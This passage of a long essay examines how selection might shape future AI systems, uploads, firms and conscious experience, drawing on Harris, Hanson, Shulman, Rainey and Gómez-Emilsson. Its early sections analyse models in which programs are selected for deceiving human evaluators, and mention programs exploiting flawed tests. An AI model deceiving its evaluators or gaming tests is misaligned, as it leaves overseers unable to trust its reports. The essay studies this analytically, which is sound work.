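Even the third row guarantees only fitness, but people care about usefulness, which Harris calls utility. Suppose programs with the highest fitness, 10, have an average utility of 3, while those with a fitness of 8 have an average utility of 6. With η-locking, the population ends up with a utility of about 3. If a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, making nearly all programs good would not be enough.

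Harris also considers a case in which human evaluators reward both real ability and success in deceiving them. He assumes that the two contributions to fitness add up, and that programs inherit ability and deception independently. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population then approaches the maximum of both. People control all the computing power in this case, so breeding can fail without any AI system going feral.

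The result depends on deception increasing fitness. Suppose deceiving an evaluator adds 5 units of fitness when it works and subtracts 20 when the evaluator catches it. Deception then increases fitness on average only if evaluators catch it less than 20% of the time. Boudry may be right that companies punish the deception they find, but whether selection favors deception depends on how much they miss.

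Harris lists other limits of his model. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances, merge their code or adjust to what people do, but real AI systems can do some of these things. The model therefore identifies conditions under which selection would favour deception, but doesn't predict that it will.

### Who sets the criterion

Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests. This would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, though he grants that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, as GenProg's did. Mathematics comes close to allowing fully objective tests. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had produced a proposed proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down under smooth external forcing. About 10,000 agents explored different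 approaches and built on promising results, and software then checked the proof. Agents can't persuade a proof checker to accept a bad proof, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a friendship is good or a life is worth living.

Lo and Zhao study what happens when the test is wrong. In their model, agents choose between two actions, and the environment determines which one succeeds in each generation. If action A succeeds 70% of the time, a lineage grows fastest when 70% of its members choose A, because some members then survive whatever happens. Suppose each generation of agents generates several variants of itself and keeps those that score best on a test, but the test wrongly rewards an even split. The more variants they generate, the sooner they reach the even split. Their scores improve, but by Lo and Zhao's formula their lineage grows about 8% less per generation than it could.

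Natural selection can eventually correct this mistake, because lineages that match the environment outgrow the others, but Lo and Zhao warn that the correction may be slow. Selection would also move the agents towards whatever makes them multiply, so people would benefit only if the agents multiplied by doing what people value.

Who decides which AI systems get copied, and by what test, matters more than whether the systems meet Lewontin's conditions. People who control copying can preserve things that blind selection would remove, but only if they select for those things or get them as a by-product of selecting for something else. The tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine measure how well an agent solves programming problems, so an agent that enjoyed the work would get the same score as one that felt nothing if they wrote the same code.

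## What will future replicators be, and what will they want?

The Darwin Gödel Machine copies whole agents, Bostrom's outsourcers copy parts of minds, and a restaurant chain copies a manual. What gets copied matters because selection tends to make parts work together when they can only be copied together. A heart doesn't compete with the liver in the same body, since neither leaves descendants unless the whole body does. If hearts could move to new bodies by themselves, the ones that spread most might harm the bodies they left.

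Whether the far future contains people depends partly on whether the winning replicators are people, parts of people, or larger things that make use of people.

| What leaves copies | What a copy inherits | What counts as a descendant | Whether a person survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mind | Memories, skills, motives and loyalties | Any later copy, and copies of that copy | Yes, if having someone's memories and character is enough to be that person |
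| Mental module | One ability, such as arithmetic | Any copy of the module, in whatever mind it runs | Only if the modules of a mind stay together |
| Organisation | Routines, training and ways of deciding | A new organisation that works like the old one | Members may live on, but the organisation can replace any of them |
| Body plus culture | Whatever builds the body, along with habits and beliefs | Anyone or anything that carries on enough of the package | No, but much of what the person was like may continue |

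### Whole minds

Copying whole minds would preserve the most of what people value. The independent scholar Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that it would also favour groups of uploaded minds whose members willingly die for the group's aims. An upload could save her state when she is most alert. For each short task, she would start a copy from that save, then delete the copy when the task was done and give its hardware to a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. No copy would run long enough for its loyalties to change, so the group could trust them all. If competition had pushed wages to subsistence, uploads who refused deletion might be unable to pay for their hardware. Shulman compares such groups to social insects and multicellular bodies in the abstract of a talk,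 *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone dies in this arrangement. Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions. On that view, deleting a copy and starting another from last night's save may be no worse than forgetting an evening. Someone who thinks each copy is a separate person would count a death for every task. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards saying that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer leaned towards saying that they die.

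The survey asked only about a person's later copies, which Shulman calls "copy-descendants". An upload might care about these copies but not about her "copy-siblings", who came from the same original and run alongside her. But she would have a reason to make her descendants less selfish than she is. If she makes two copies and cares about both equally, she is more likely to get what she wants if they also care equally about each other.

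Hanson doubts that such groups would grow very large. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that copies in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to combine what they learn in one mind. A group that keeps going back to a single saved mind would lose much of what its members discover. He also thinks property rights and contracts could provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. For example, an upload might agree, before being copied, that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for itself. These arguments are a good reason to expect many competing families of copies instead of one, but they offer little hope of long lives, because Hanson's uploads also die when their money runs out.

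### Modules and merged minds

If modules replicate separately, a person is only a temporary arrangement of them. People don't usually value modules for their own sake. Bostrom notes that nobody thinks it is wrong to erase a piece of computer code, or that a surgeon harms anyone by removing a damaged module from a brain if the rest then works better.

Genes also recombine, and almost every child has a mix that no one has had before, but whole people still exist. Genes can build well-organised bodies because nearly all the genes in a body are passed on by the same route, through eggs or sperm, so a gene that ruins the body usually ruins its own chances of being passed on. An arithmetic module rented by a thousand minds doesn't depend on any one of them in this way. Competition among modules would tend to preserve minds only if the modules in a mind, like the genes in a body, mostly had to spread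 by the same route.

Minds could also merge. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) note that 200 to 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. When surgeons cut these fibres, the result seems to be two minds in one head, so connecting two brains with a similar number of fibres might turn two minds into one. The technology they describe was far from this, as one device that let a person control a robotic hand by thought had 96 electrodes.

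People might also copy only single memories. If an economist copies a physicist's knowledge of magnetism, the copy is a descendant of that knowledge, not of the physicist. Sotala and Valpola expect the boundaries of personal identity to weaken over time. It would then be hard to count people, let alone each person's descendants.

### Organisations and packages

Firms compete but rarely reproduce. The biologist Paul Rainey explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) how AI could change this. Suppose a firm's routines, knowledge, training and decision rules were stored in a portable AI system. The firm's owners could copy the system to a new site and hire new staff, and the new business would closely resemble its parent. Competition could then favour the businesses that most reliably produced others like themselves. Rainey expects these businesses to choose, train and keep staff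 according to how well the staff complied with the system. The staff's wishes would affect the next generation of firms only to the extent that they affected the work.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them, bodily or cultural, code for their behaviour and their descendants' behaviour. He thinks most human "genes" have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. AI systems that learn laughter, love and law from people would inherit them in this sense, so he calls future AI systems "literally our descendants" and says it is an evolutionary mistake to fight them for being strange.

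*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, replies, "Descendants on which lineage?" A person carries many separate lines of inheritance, and an AI system might continue the cultural ones while the DNA died out. The post adds that, by Hanson's definition, even the gut bacteria that people excrete would be their descendants.

The reply is right that these lines can have opposed interests. A religion with celibate priests can spread its beliefs while keeping the priests from passing on their genes. The same blog attributes modern birth rates to this conflict. When people learned mostly from their families, an idea that left a family childless tended to die out with that family, but an idea that passes between strangers can spread even if the people who hold it have few children. Economists usually give more weight to schooling, women's wages and falling child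 mortality. Whatever the cause, selection acts on genes and culture as a unit only while they are passed on together.

### How parts lose their independence

Several times in the history of life, parts that once reproduced separately have come to reproduce as one. Biologists call each such change a transition in individuality. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, compares the result to a set of Russian dolls. A honeybee colony contains bees, which contain cells, which contain chromosomes made of genes. The cells also contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy and descend from free-living bacteria. The parts that join may be relatives, as when single cells stayed together and became bodies, or unrelated, as when one microbe began to live inside another.

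It is hard to see how this could start, since a clump of cells has no way to reproduce as a clump until it has evolved one. Rainey's answer is that the surroundings can provide a way at first, which he calls scaffolding. He imagines pond microbes that need oxygen from the surface. A single cell settles on a reed, and its descendants form a mat around the stem. When the mat grows too heavy, it sinks, and a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed. The new mat that grows there is in effect the other mat's offspring, and resembles it. Selection has now begun to act on mats, although no cell evolved to live in one. Cells that multiply fast but sink their mat early may lose to slower cells whose mat lasts longer.

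An experiment in his laboratory shows how strong this can be. The researchers put red and green bacteria of the same strain into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each survivor. When they picked survivors at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they picked the communities with the most even mix, which looked yellow, both colours persisted. Because the researchers chose the survivors, the experiment shows what selection on groups can do, but not how often it occurs in nature.

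Most cells in a body have lost their independence and die with the body, like the DNA in a hen's wing. Cancer cells start multiplying on their own, and in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, tumours have become lineages that spread from one animal to another.

People would mind having no future, though as far as anyone knows a skin cell doesn't. Rainey imagines human groups organised like beehives, in which one woman bears all the children and everyone else works for her line. He calls this "truly horrific" but thinks it is extremely unlikely, because human societies don't leave offspring societies as hives do, and individuals would gain by breaking the rules.

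### Humans and AI as one unit

Rainey thinks people could form a unit with AI much more easily. He imagines a law that requires everyone to carry an AI device and requires parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. The devices would differ because each had learned from its owner, and they would influence their owners' health, beliefs and choice of spouse. Some person-device pairs would then have more children than others, and the children would inherit both the genes and the device's contents. The pairs would therefore meet Lewontin's conditions even though the device was not encoded in human DNA. If selection favoured closer cooperation, people might eventually be unable to live without their devices, and the law would no longer be needed.

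*Autogenic transitions in individuality* also describes other routes. Large AI systems might influence which people have children, even if the systems never reproduce. AI systems might also evolve as separate lineages and later become people's partners, as free-living microbes did. The paper presents inheritance by children as the clearest way for something people made to become part of a new individual.

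If humans and AI combined into a single entity, humans might not control it. When two microbes formed the first complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them.

Rainey calls transitions of this kind "imminently realizable". A government could pass his law within a generation, but selection on the pairs would be slow. At the pace of human generations, a rare type with a 1% advantage needs tens of thousands of years to spread. The pairs would also have to keep resembling their parents. Today a company can send the same update to every phone overnight, which removes most of the inherited differences between devices. Rainey answers part of this by pointing out that AI, unlike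 a hammer, learns and responds, so people and devices could come to depend on each other quickly. But that would be transmission change, and the people who write the updates would have more influence over it than selection would.

### Hanson's argument about evolved values

Hanson expects whichever unit wins to want more descendants and to know that it does. He argued in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that evolution favours creatures that do whatever leaves more descendants in the long run, and brains with habits that help them do it. We can describe many brains as having beliefs about what will happen and values that rank the outcomes. An evolved brain should then behave roughly as if it had accurate beliefs and valued descendants, at least in the conditions where it evolved.

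A creature can act in ways that help it leave descendants without having any idea of descendants. A squirrel that buries nuts behaves as if it were planning for its young, although it may only feel an urge to dig. Humans can think abstractly, but what they value is still, in Hanson's words, "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". A habit works only while conditions stay much the same, whereas a creature that knows its goal can work out what to do when they change. Someone who ate only to leave descendants would cut down on sugar as soon as it began to harm her chances, while selection would need many generations to weaken a sweet tooth. Hanson concludes that, with enough further selection, our descendants will "directly and abstractly know" that they value having more descendants.

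He thinks this holds for both biological and artificial descendants, in any society that leaves room for selection. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their rules, selection will favour those who please the mob as a means to having descendants. The same goes for people who need a government's permission to reproduce. If whole communities reproduce as units, he expects them to value the reproduction of the community and of its parts. He sees no way out except to stop evolution, which he thinks would require giving up too much.

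Hanson warns against confusing evolutionary success with spreading one habit. Someone who gets more people to use the colour purple isn't necessarily winning at evolution. If promoting purple leaves them less time to pass on everything else that made them promote it, their kind will become rarer, and purple will decline too. For example, suppose a thousand enthusiasts each persuade ten people to wear purple, but each leaves only 0.9 enthusiasts, on average, in the next generation. Purple gains 10,000 wearers at first, but the number falls to about 1,000 after 22 generations.

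The example works only if converts don't persuade anyone else. If each converts more than one other person, purple can keep spreading after the original enthusiasts have died out, just as texts spread on Facebook without anyone having children. Purple is then a replicator, and whether its promoters are losing depends on whether we measure the spread of the colour or the survival of the original enthusiasts.

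### A thousand drives

Human minds look like evidence against Hanson's prediction. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks why evolution, which selects only for fitness, produced creatures who had no concept of fitness until modern times. Nobody is born wanting to spread their genes. People have what he calls "a thousand shards of desire", for things like food, sex, friends, status and music, and they go on wanting these things when they use contraception.

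His explanation is that evolution had to work with brains that couldn't plan far ahead. An animal that eats fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. It can't foresee these later steps, but it can learn to get more of whatever tastes sweet. Evolution therefore attached rewards to things that happened soon and usually led to offspring. When human ancestors began to reason, they reasoned about how to get what they already found rewarding. Adding reasoning to the old rewards was a much smaller change than replacing them with a single goal. Until people understood what leads to reproductive success, an agent who pursued it directly would have done badly anyway.

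This explains why people don't value fitness now, but it doesn't show that their descendants never will. Yudkowsky grants that another billion years of natural selection might produce creatures that value it. Engineers who could rewrite minds might produce them much sooner, since they could make large changes that evolution can't make in small steps. A reader of his essay argued that evolution already has variation to act on, because some people strongly want to have and raise children. But wanting to raise children is different from wanting to have descendants, since adoption can satisfy the first desire without the second.

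Even a very intelligent agent might do better with some separate drives than with only the goal of having descendants. Nobody can calculate how a friendship formed today will affect the number of their great-grandchildren, but people's liking for friends reflects what helped many generations of their ancestors. Another reader compared wanting a pure fitness maximiser to wanting a chess player that always makes the right move, which nobody could build without first solving chess. An explicit goal of having descendants would be most useful where conditions had changed and old drives were misleading. The more likely result may be a mind that wants descendants and also keeps many other desires for as long as they are useful.

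Hanson has since moved in this direction. In *More On Evolved Values*, he suggests that the conscious mind is mostly a "press secretary", whose job is to make a good impression on others. Part of an agent might know that it wants lasting influence, while the conscious part sincerely declares other values to show which allies it supports. Different agents would declare different values, so the future might look more like the present than he had expected. But he adds that the gap between declared values and decisions must shrink when others can watch the decisions closely. If auditors could inspect an upload's mind, she might have to act on the values she declared or stop declaring them.

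### Copies of what?

A reader of that post asked Hanson what such an agent would want to reproduce. The reader wrote that you wouldn't be happy with a million children if they were "mindless frogs". Hanson had raised a similar question in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, where he could find no principled way to decide which of the influences that formed him to accept and which to reject as errors. So he was tempted to treat winning at natural selection as his core value and everything else as a guess about how to win. A reader offered him two futures. In one, his descendants are small rodents with little intelligence, and friendly aliens spread them around the galaxy for millions of years. In the other, they are intelligent people, but there are far fewer of them and the aliens confine them to Earth. The reader expected him to choose the people.

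Most of us would, which shows that people today care what their descendants are like, but that doesn't refute a forecast about what selection will lead later minds to want. The frogs and rodents also couldn't hold the goal Hanson predicts, since they can't think about descendants in the abstract. If creatures like them outcompeted the rest, they would have many descendants, but no one would value having them.

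The more serious difficulty is that the goal can't guide any choice until someone defines a descendant. Suppose an upload can make a thousand exact copies of herself, or ten thousand that share her skills but not her memories, or license her language module to a million other minds. Which option produces the most descendants depends on the definition. She might also make no copies and grow by taking over more hardware. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that the future may have no clear individuals, so control of resources will matter more than reproduction.

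Hanson could answer that selection will settle the definition. If one upload counts only exact copies and another counts licensed modules, the definition that spreads will be the one that leads its holders to make more minds that share it. This is a good answer, but it implies only that successful agents will want more of whatever passes on that want, which could be whole people, fragments of minds or firms run by software. We still wouldn't know whether anyone we would recognise as a person will be among them.

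### More than one stable outcome

In a note added to his 2021 post, Hanson granted that there may be many equilibria, states in which no rival type can do better than the types already there. In some of them, the behavior that leaves the most descendants might also promote other things people value.

For instance, suppose singing reduces the number of copies an upload makes by 5%. Singers lend only to other singers, and an upload whom every lender refused would make 10% fewer copies. If 80% of lenders are singers, a non-singer makes 8% fewer copies, which is a bigger loss than the 5% from singing, so singing spreads. If 20% are singers, a non-singer makes only 2% fewer, so singing declines. There are therefore two stable outcomes. Everyone ends up singing if more than half of lenders sing at the start, and no one does if fewer than half do.

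Hanson doubts that anyone could maintain the conditions for a good equilibrium for long, and he thinks the equilibrium might drift towards other values. In the example, a singer who quietly lent to reliable non-singers could earn more than one who refused. If such lenders spread, non-singers would no longer be at a disadvantage, and people would stop singing.

### Enjoyment as a means

An agent who wanted only more copies of herself could still have a pleasant life. She might love music, and an evening of it might help her work better the next day. But wanting copies gives her no reason to keep music once something else restores her as well. If a pill did so in a tenth of the time, she would take the pill and not regret the music. She would treat friendship and her own happiness the same way.

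She would not be eudaemonic in Bostrom's sense, however much she enjoyed herself, because she would do nothing for its own sake. She would be closer to what the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez-Emilsson calls a "pure replicator", an intelligence that uses all its resources to survive and copy itself and is indifferent to how anyone feels.

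## Would conscious experience survive selection?

A pure replicator copies itself without valuing anyone's feelings, but it may still have feelings, or produce things that do. *The Universal Plot* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2017) suggests that our genes are pure replicators. Yet genes built animals that enjoy eating and dread predators. So a future full of pure replicators might or might not contain experience, depending on whether experience helps them get copied.

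Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the pain of a burn. Many people think nothing would matter without them. A mind that felt nothing could not enjoy its successes or suffer from its failures, which is why Bostrom counts even an immensely rich society of unfeeling modules as a disaster. Friendship and music matter at least partly because of how they feel, so losing experience would also mean losing much else that people value.

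### How selection can affect experience

Fitch, Allen and Roskies point out in *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness* that natural selection acts only on the outward results of what goes on in a mind. Similarly, a breeder who wants dogs that feel less pain can only pick the ones that limp and whimper less, which may include dogs that hurt just as much but don't show it. An experience that changed nothing an animal did could not help the animal survive. What happens to experience under selection therefore depends on how it is related to the physical processes that have outward results.

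Experience might do nothing. In *Are We Automata?* (1879), the psychologist William James described a theory, defended by T. H. Huxley among others, that the brain moves the body and feelings are only a side effect. Selection can't favour such a side effect, but it might keep one by accident. Human blood is red because of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen, but the redness itself doesn't help. Octopuses carry oxygen with a different molecule, and their blood is blue. Feelings that did nothing would likewise last only as long as the brain processes that produced them. The philosopher Walter Veit (2025), in *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, writes that selection would have removed consciousness if it brought no benefit. That follows only if consciousness has a disadvantage of its own, which the redness of blood does not.

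Experience might instead be a kind of information processing. On this view, called functionalism, pain is what a system does with signals of damage, and a computer that did the same would feel pain too. Feelings then have effects because the processing does. However, different processes can often give the same answer, as when one child works out 7 × 8 by adding and another looks it up in a table. Gómez-Emilsson notes that functionalists usually care about this difference, and would deny that a machine was conscious if it found all its replies in an enormous look-up table. So even if experience is a kind of processing, a mind that gave all the same answers as a conscious one might lack it.

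Experience might also be one of several physical ways to do a job. In *A Role for Qualia*, Rapaport (2022) compares the physical state that plays the part of red in a mind to a set that plays the part of the number 3. Mathematicians can construct 3 out of sets in several ways, and any of them works if it behaves as 3 should. If another state could play the part of red using fewer resources and without feeling like anything, minds that used it would have an advantage.

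| If experience is... | Can selection favour it? | When would it disappear? |
|---|---|---|
| A side effect that does nothing | No, only the process that produces it | When a process without the side effect does better |
| The same thing as certain information processing | Yes, by favouring that processing | When a different kind of processing does better |
| One physical way of doing a job | Yes, while it is the best way | When something unfeeling does the job more cheaply |

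These views explain differently why we feel anything, but on all of them experience lasts only until something unfeeling competes better. Panpsychists would say that all matter has some experience, so nothing is wholly unfeeling. Even if they are right, selection could break up rich, unified minds like ours and leave only faint, scattered feelings.

Selection could favour unfeeling minds over conscious ones even if no unfeeling mind could behave exactly like us. The unfeeling minds would only have to do the jobs that get minds copied, and use fewer resources to do them. Philosophers have argued for decades about "zombies", imaginary beings that behave exactly like us but feel nothing. Fitch and colleagues reply that if experience does something that nothing else in an animal does, a zombie could not do it, and so would not behave like us. That may well be true, but it doesn't rule out unfeeling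 rivals that behave differently from us.

### A dispute about doing without qualia

In 2004 members of a mailing list on advanced technology discussed this question after Bostrom sent them his essay on evolution. One of them, Jeff Medina, thought that nobody would gain anything by engineering qualia out of a mind. He wrote that blind people are no fitter than people who can see. He thought that when pain stops someone from thinking clearly, the cause is the link between the pain and the reaction, not the pain itself.

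Michael Wilson disagreed in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He argued that such links are a large part of what a feeling is, so engineers can't change either without changing the other. He also thought that human subjectivity depends on irrational habits and poor insight into our own minds, so a mind that reasoned correctly and could inspect itself fully would always be more efficient. But he didn't want people to become such minds, because without qualia we could no longer understand other people's feelings through our own, and he believed most morality grew out of such empathy. He took comfort in thinking that people could improve a mind a great deal without removing its subjectivity.

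Medina's comparison doesn't isolate experience, because blind people lack the information that light carries as well as the experience of seeing. Blindsight is a closer test. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet when asked to guess, they can often point to a light there. So a human brain can do some visual work without reported experience, but people with blindsight do this less well than people with normal sight and seldom act on such information unprompted.

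Wilson's "always" also needs more support. He had no design for an unfeeling mind to compare with a feeling one. Engineers might also be able to correct many of the faults he listed, such as bias and poor self-knowledge, without changing the experience of seeing red.

### James's argument from pleasure and pain

James thought evolution gives evidence that feelings have effects. Consciousness seems to have developed gradually, as useful organs do, and to be greatest in animals with large, complicated brains. If a physiologist removes a frog's cerebral hemispheres, the frog behaves like a machine and croaks once each time someone pinches it under the arms. A frog with a whole brain might croak, leap or do nothing. James concluded that a complex brain can adapt to almost anything but is unreliable, like dice that might land on any number. He suggested that consciousness loads the dice in favour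 of actions that serve the animal's interests.

Eleven years later he added a stronger argument. Burns, hunger and suffocation feel bad, while food, and rest after hard work, feel good. We can explain this if feelings affect behaviour. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and drown, so its kind would leave no descendants. But if feelings have no effects, animals would behave exactly as they do now even if burns were delightful and breathing were agony. Selection could then never have matched feelings to what helps and harms us, and the match would be an astonishing coincidence.

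James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of being drunk. He thought these experiences were too rare, or too unimportant to survival, for selection to have corrected them. If every river ran with alcohol, people would by now have evolved either to hate it or to drink it without harm.

The main reply is that feeling and behaviour may have a common cause. *Why Are We Conscious?*, by the economists Bidner and Francois (2025), treats both as effects of a "cognitive state" of the brain. Touching a hot stove puts the brain into a state that both pulls the hand away and produces a feeling of pain. The movement and the pain go together even if the pain does nothing, just as a falling barometer goes with a storm because low air pressure causes both.

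This explains why people feel something when they pull their hands away, but not why they feel pain instead of pleasure. Even if a law of nature attached bad feelings to brain states that make animals avoid things, the match would still be a coincidence, because the law could have been the other way round. The coincidence disappears if the feeling and the brain state are the same thing, as Veit holds. For him, feeling bad is being in a state that steers the animal away from something, so there is no separate feeling that could fail to match. James's argument is therefore strong evidence against the view that feelings do nothing, but it can't settle whether feelings are a kind of processing or one of several possible ways to do a job.

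The argument also covers only pleasure and pain. If one person had always seen red as others see green, she would still call tomatoes red and stop at the same traffic lights as everyone else. Survival doesn't seem to require red to look the way it does. Even for pain, the argument shows at most that feelings were useful in brains that evolved, and engineers may find ways to make a system avoid harm without them.

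### What consciousness may be for

Knowing what experience has been useful for helps us judge whether engineered minds would need it. Researchers have proposed many functions, and each proposal might be right about some part of consciousness. Fitch and colleagues expect this of many of the proposals they survey.

The biologists Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg connect consciousness with what they call "unlimited associative learning". A simple animal may learn that one smell means food, but an animal with this ability can learn about a new combination of sights, sounds and smells, and build on that lesson later. They think all vertebrates can do this, along with octopuses and their relatives and some arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs. In their view, the ability appeared more than 500 million years ago and evolved several times, which suggests that it was very useful.

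This is good evidence that such learning was useful, but weaker evidence that it requires experience, because scientists have no agreed test for which animals feel anything. Some researchers instead identify abilities that go with reported awareness in people, such as learning to link a signal with something that follows after a pause, and then look for the same abilities in other animals. Engineered minds would also have to learn flexibly, but computer programs already learn complicated combinations from examples, so either some of these programs have experiences or this kind of learning doesn't require any.

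Another account concerns how animals choose between competing needs. An animal may be thirsty, hungry and in danger at once, and has to decide what to do first. Veit and several other researchers think valence (how good or bad an experience feels) provides a common scale for comparing such needs. Experiments on trade-offs offer some support. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and the crabs left less readily when the shell was a kind they preferred. They were apparently weighing the shock against the value of the shell, which a simple reflex would not do.

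Any agent with several needs has to weigh them, so the weighing will probably last as long as agents do. But a delivery robot can weigh a low battery against a deadline by comparing two numbers, and few people think it feels anything. Veit would not count every such comparison as feeling. He is undecided even about sea slugs, and would want evidence that an animal makes trade-offs and has to manage a complex body and way of life before concluding that it feels. If he is right that feeling is the same thing as a sufficiently complex control system of this kind, a robot with one would feel too. But he accepts that consciousness might disappear in lineages where it is no longer useful, as legs did in snakes.

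Bidner and Francois doubt that experience helps an individual to do anything, because they argue that for any proposed function, one can imagine a mechanism that does the same without experience. In their model, experience evolved because it helped cooperative people find one another. People choose partners partly by how they describe their feelings, for instance about cheating a friend. To imitate a cooperative person, a selfish one has to learn what that person's inner life is like, and the richer it is, the harder it is to imitate.

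Suppose two cooperators who work together get 3 units each, and two cheats get 2 each. When a cheat works with a cooperator, the cheat gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1. A cheat who is sure of finding a cooperative partner gains 3 units by pretending to be cooperative, so pretending isn't worthwhile if it uses up more than 3. Cooperators then work with one another and get 3 each, while cheats get 2. A rich inner life can spread in this case if the extra brainpower it requires uses up less than 1 unit.

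The main evidence for this account is that it fits some familiar facts. For example, the model requires experience to be private, and it is. If people could observe one another's inner lives directly, cooperators would be easy to recognise, and selection would act against a burdensome inner life that no longer served as a signal. The same would apply to minds that an auditor can read. But Bidner and Francois's criticism of other theories also applies to their own. In their model, an inner life is a set of labels that a brain attaches to its own states. An unfeeling machine could also label its states and report them, and a cheat would find those reports just as hard to learn.

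So each of these functions might outlast experience. An exact upload would start with the same processing as the original brain, and if functionalists are right, it would feel the same. Any loss of experience would then come later, as engineers replaced parts of the upload with faster ones. They could tell whether a new part gave the same answers as the old one, but perhaps not whether the upload still felt anything.

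### Efficiency and valence

Gómez-Emilsson has modelled mathematically how someone might choose between such parts. The chooser could be a person, a firm or a machine that needs a system to do some task, and the system could be anything from a brain to a computer. Each system has an efficiency e, which depends on how well it turns inputs into the right outputs, given limits on, for example, energy, time and temperature. It also has a valence v, which is how good or bad the system feels when it handles a given input. The chooser combines the two into a utility, U(e, v), averages this over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, and picks the system with the highest average. An altruistic chooser prefers systems that feel better, other things being equal, while a pure replicator considers only efficiency.

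He leaves open how much weight an altruist gives to valence. Suppose valence runs from −10 to 10, and an altruist adds half of it to efficiency:

| | Efficiency | Valence | Utility to a pure replicator | Utility to this altruist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | −5 | 100 | 97.5 |
| System B | 98 | +5 | 98 | 100.5 |

The pure replicator chooses A and the altruist chooses B, but neither wants anyone to suffer. If they make copies at a rate proportional to the efficiency of the systems they use, the ratio of A's users to B's users grows by about 2% per round. Starting from equal numbers, A's users make up two-thirds of the population after about 35 rounds, 88% after 100, and 99% after 228.

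Much depends on how closely copying follows efficiency. If these systems did only a tenth of their users' work, and the rest went equally well for everyone, the advantage would shrink to 0.2% and the doubling would take about 350 rounds. Altruism might also bring benefits that make up for the lost efficiency. If a country fined A's users 3 units per round, B's users there would do better, by 98 to 97. But Gómez-Emilsson worries that a neighbouring country without the fine would become more efficient and eventually take over the first, and the reward for altruism would be lost. He would look for environments that inherently reward altruism, but he doesn't say what those might be.

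The model's valence may not be measurable either. Gómez-Emilsson himself calls the claim that it can be measured "highly controversial". He thinks every experience has a mathematical structure that determines how good or bad it feels, and that scientists could in principle work out this structure from the physical system. If nobody can measure valence, pure replicators lose nothing, because they never use it. Altruists would have to guess, and might give up efficiency every round for a system that feels no better than its rival, or feels nothing.

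Gómez-Emilsson also lists seven background assumptions, which he says support one another and should be considered together. One is that consciousness is as real as the mass of an electron. The philosopher Keith Frankish, by contrast, thinks the usual idea of qualia, as private qualities whose nature we know by looking inward, has no place in a scientific theory. Another assumption is "open individualism", the view that we are all in some sense one consciousness. The model doesn't depend on this view, since a chooser can care about a system's feelings without thinking they are her own. But it requires strong selection. Gómez-Emilsson assumes that natural selection works at every level, possibly even among universes, but selection on firms and customs is often weak.

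### Whether good or bad feelings work better

The model predicts that choosers will become indifferent to feelings, but not what those feelings will be. If B had been the more efficient system, pure replicators would have chosen it and filled the world with contented workers, without caring about them.

In the best case Gómez-Emilsson can imagine, positive feelings are more efficient than any alternative for every task. The most ruthless competitors would then produce enormous amounts of bliss. He says this would be so lucky that it would probably make him believe in a benevolent God. In the worst case, only negative feelings are useful, and in the long run every mind either suffers or feels nothing. He would then want people to stop evolution if they could. Fully optimised minds might also have no use for experience of any kind.

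He thinks it much more likely that both kinds of feeling will be useful for some tasks, as they are in animals, where fear helps with escaping and pleasure helps with finding food. He points out that happy people tend to be more motivated and productive. But brains are only a small sample of possible minds, because evolution could try only small changes to the brains that already existed. He would like researchers to find out which tasks good feelings are best for, so that people could encourage ways of life that depend on those tasks. He adds that this knowledge could be extremely dangerous, presumably because it would also show where suffering is useful.

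In *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), a talk on the website of BLTC Research, the philosopher David Pearce suggests a way for minds to do without bad feelings altogether. He argues that an animal needs only to feel the difference between better and worse. It could learn to avoid a fire because touching it felt "not-quite-as-wonderful" as leaving it alone. For example, a mind that scores three options at −10, −2 and 0 will choose the third. If it adds 100 to each score, the options are at 90, 98 and 100, and it will still choose the third.

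If the overall level of feeling makes no difference to behaviour, selection won't raise or lower it. People could then choose the level without selection undoing their choice, because happy minds would leave as many copies as miserable ones. In human brains, though, the level does seem to matter. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, but they lack the warning as well as the hurt. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, recognise pain but don't mind it, and they too tend not to protect themselves. This suggests that in our brains pain warns us largely by hurting, although a redesigned brain might use a milder signal.

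### Choosing happier children

Pearce predicts that in a thousand years suffering of any kind will be biologically impossible. People's moods tend to return to a typical level after good or bad events, and that level is partly inherited. Pearce thinks parents will raise it by choosing a higher one for their children. When he informally asked people what level they would pick for a child on a scale from 1 to 10, most said 8 or 9, and a surprising number said 10. He adds that happy children are more fun to raise and more likely to succeed. If each generation chose a little more happiness, the average would rise without government planning.

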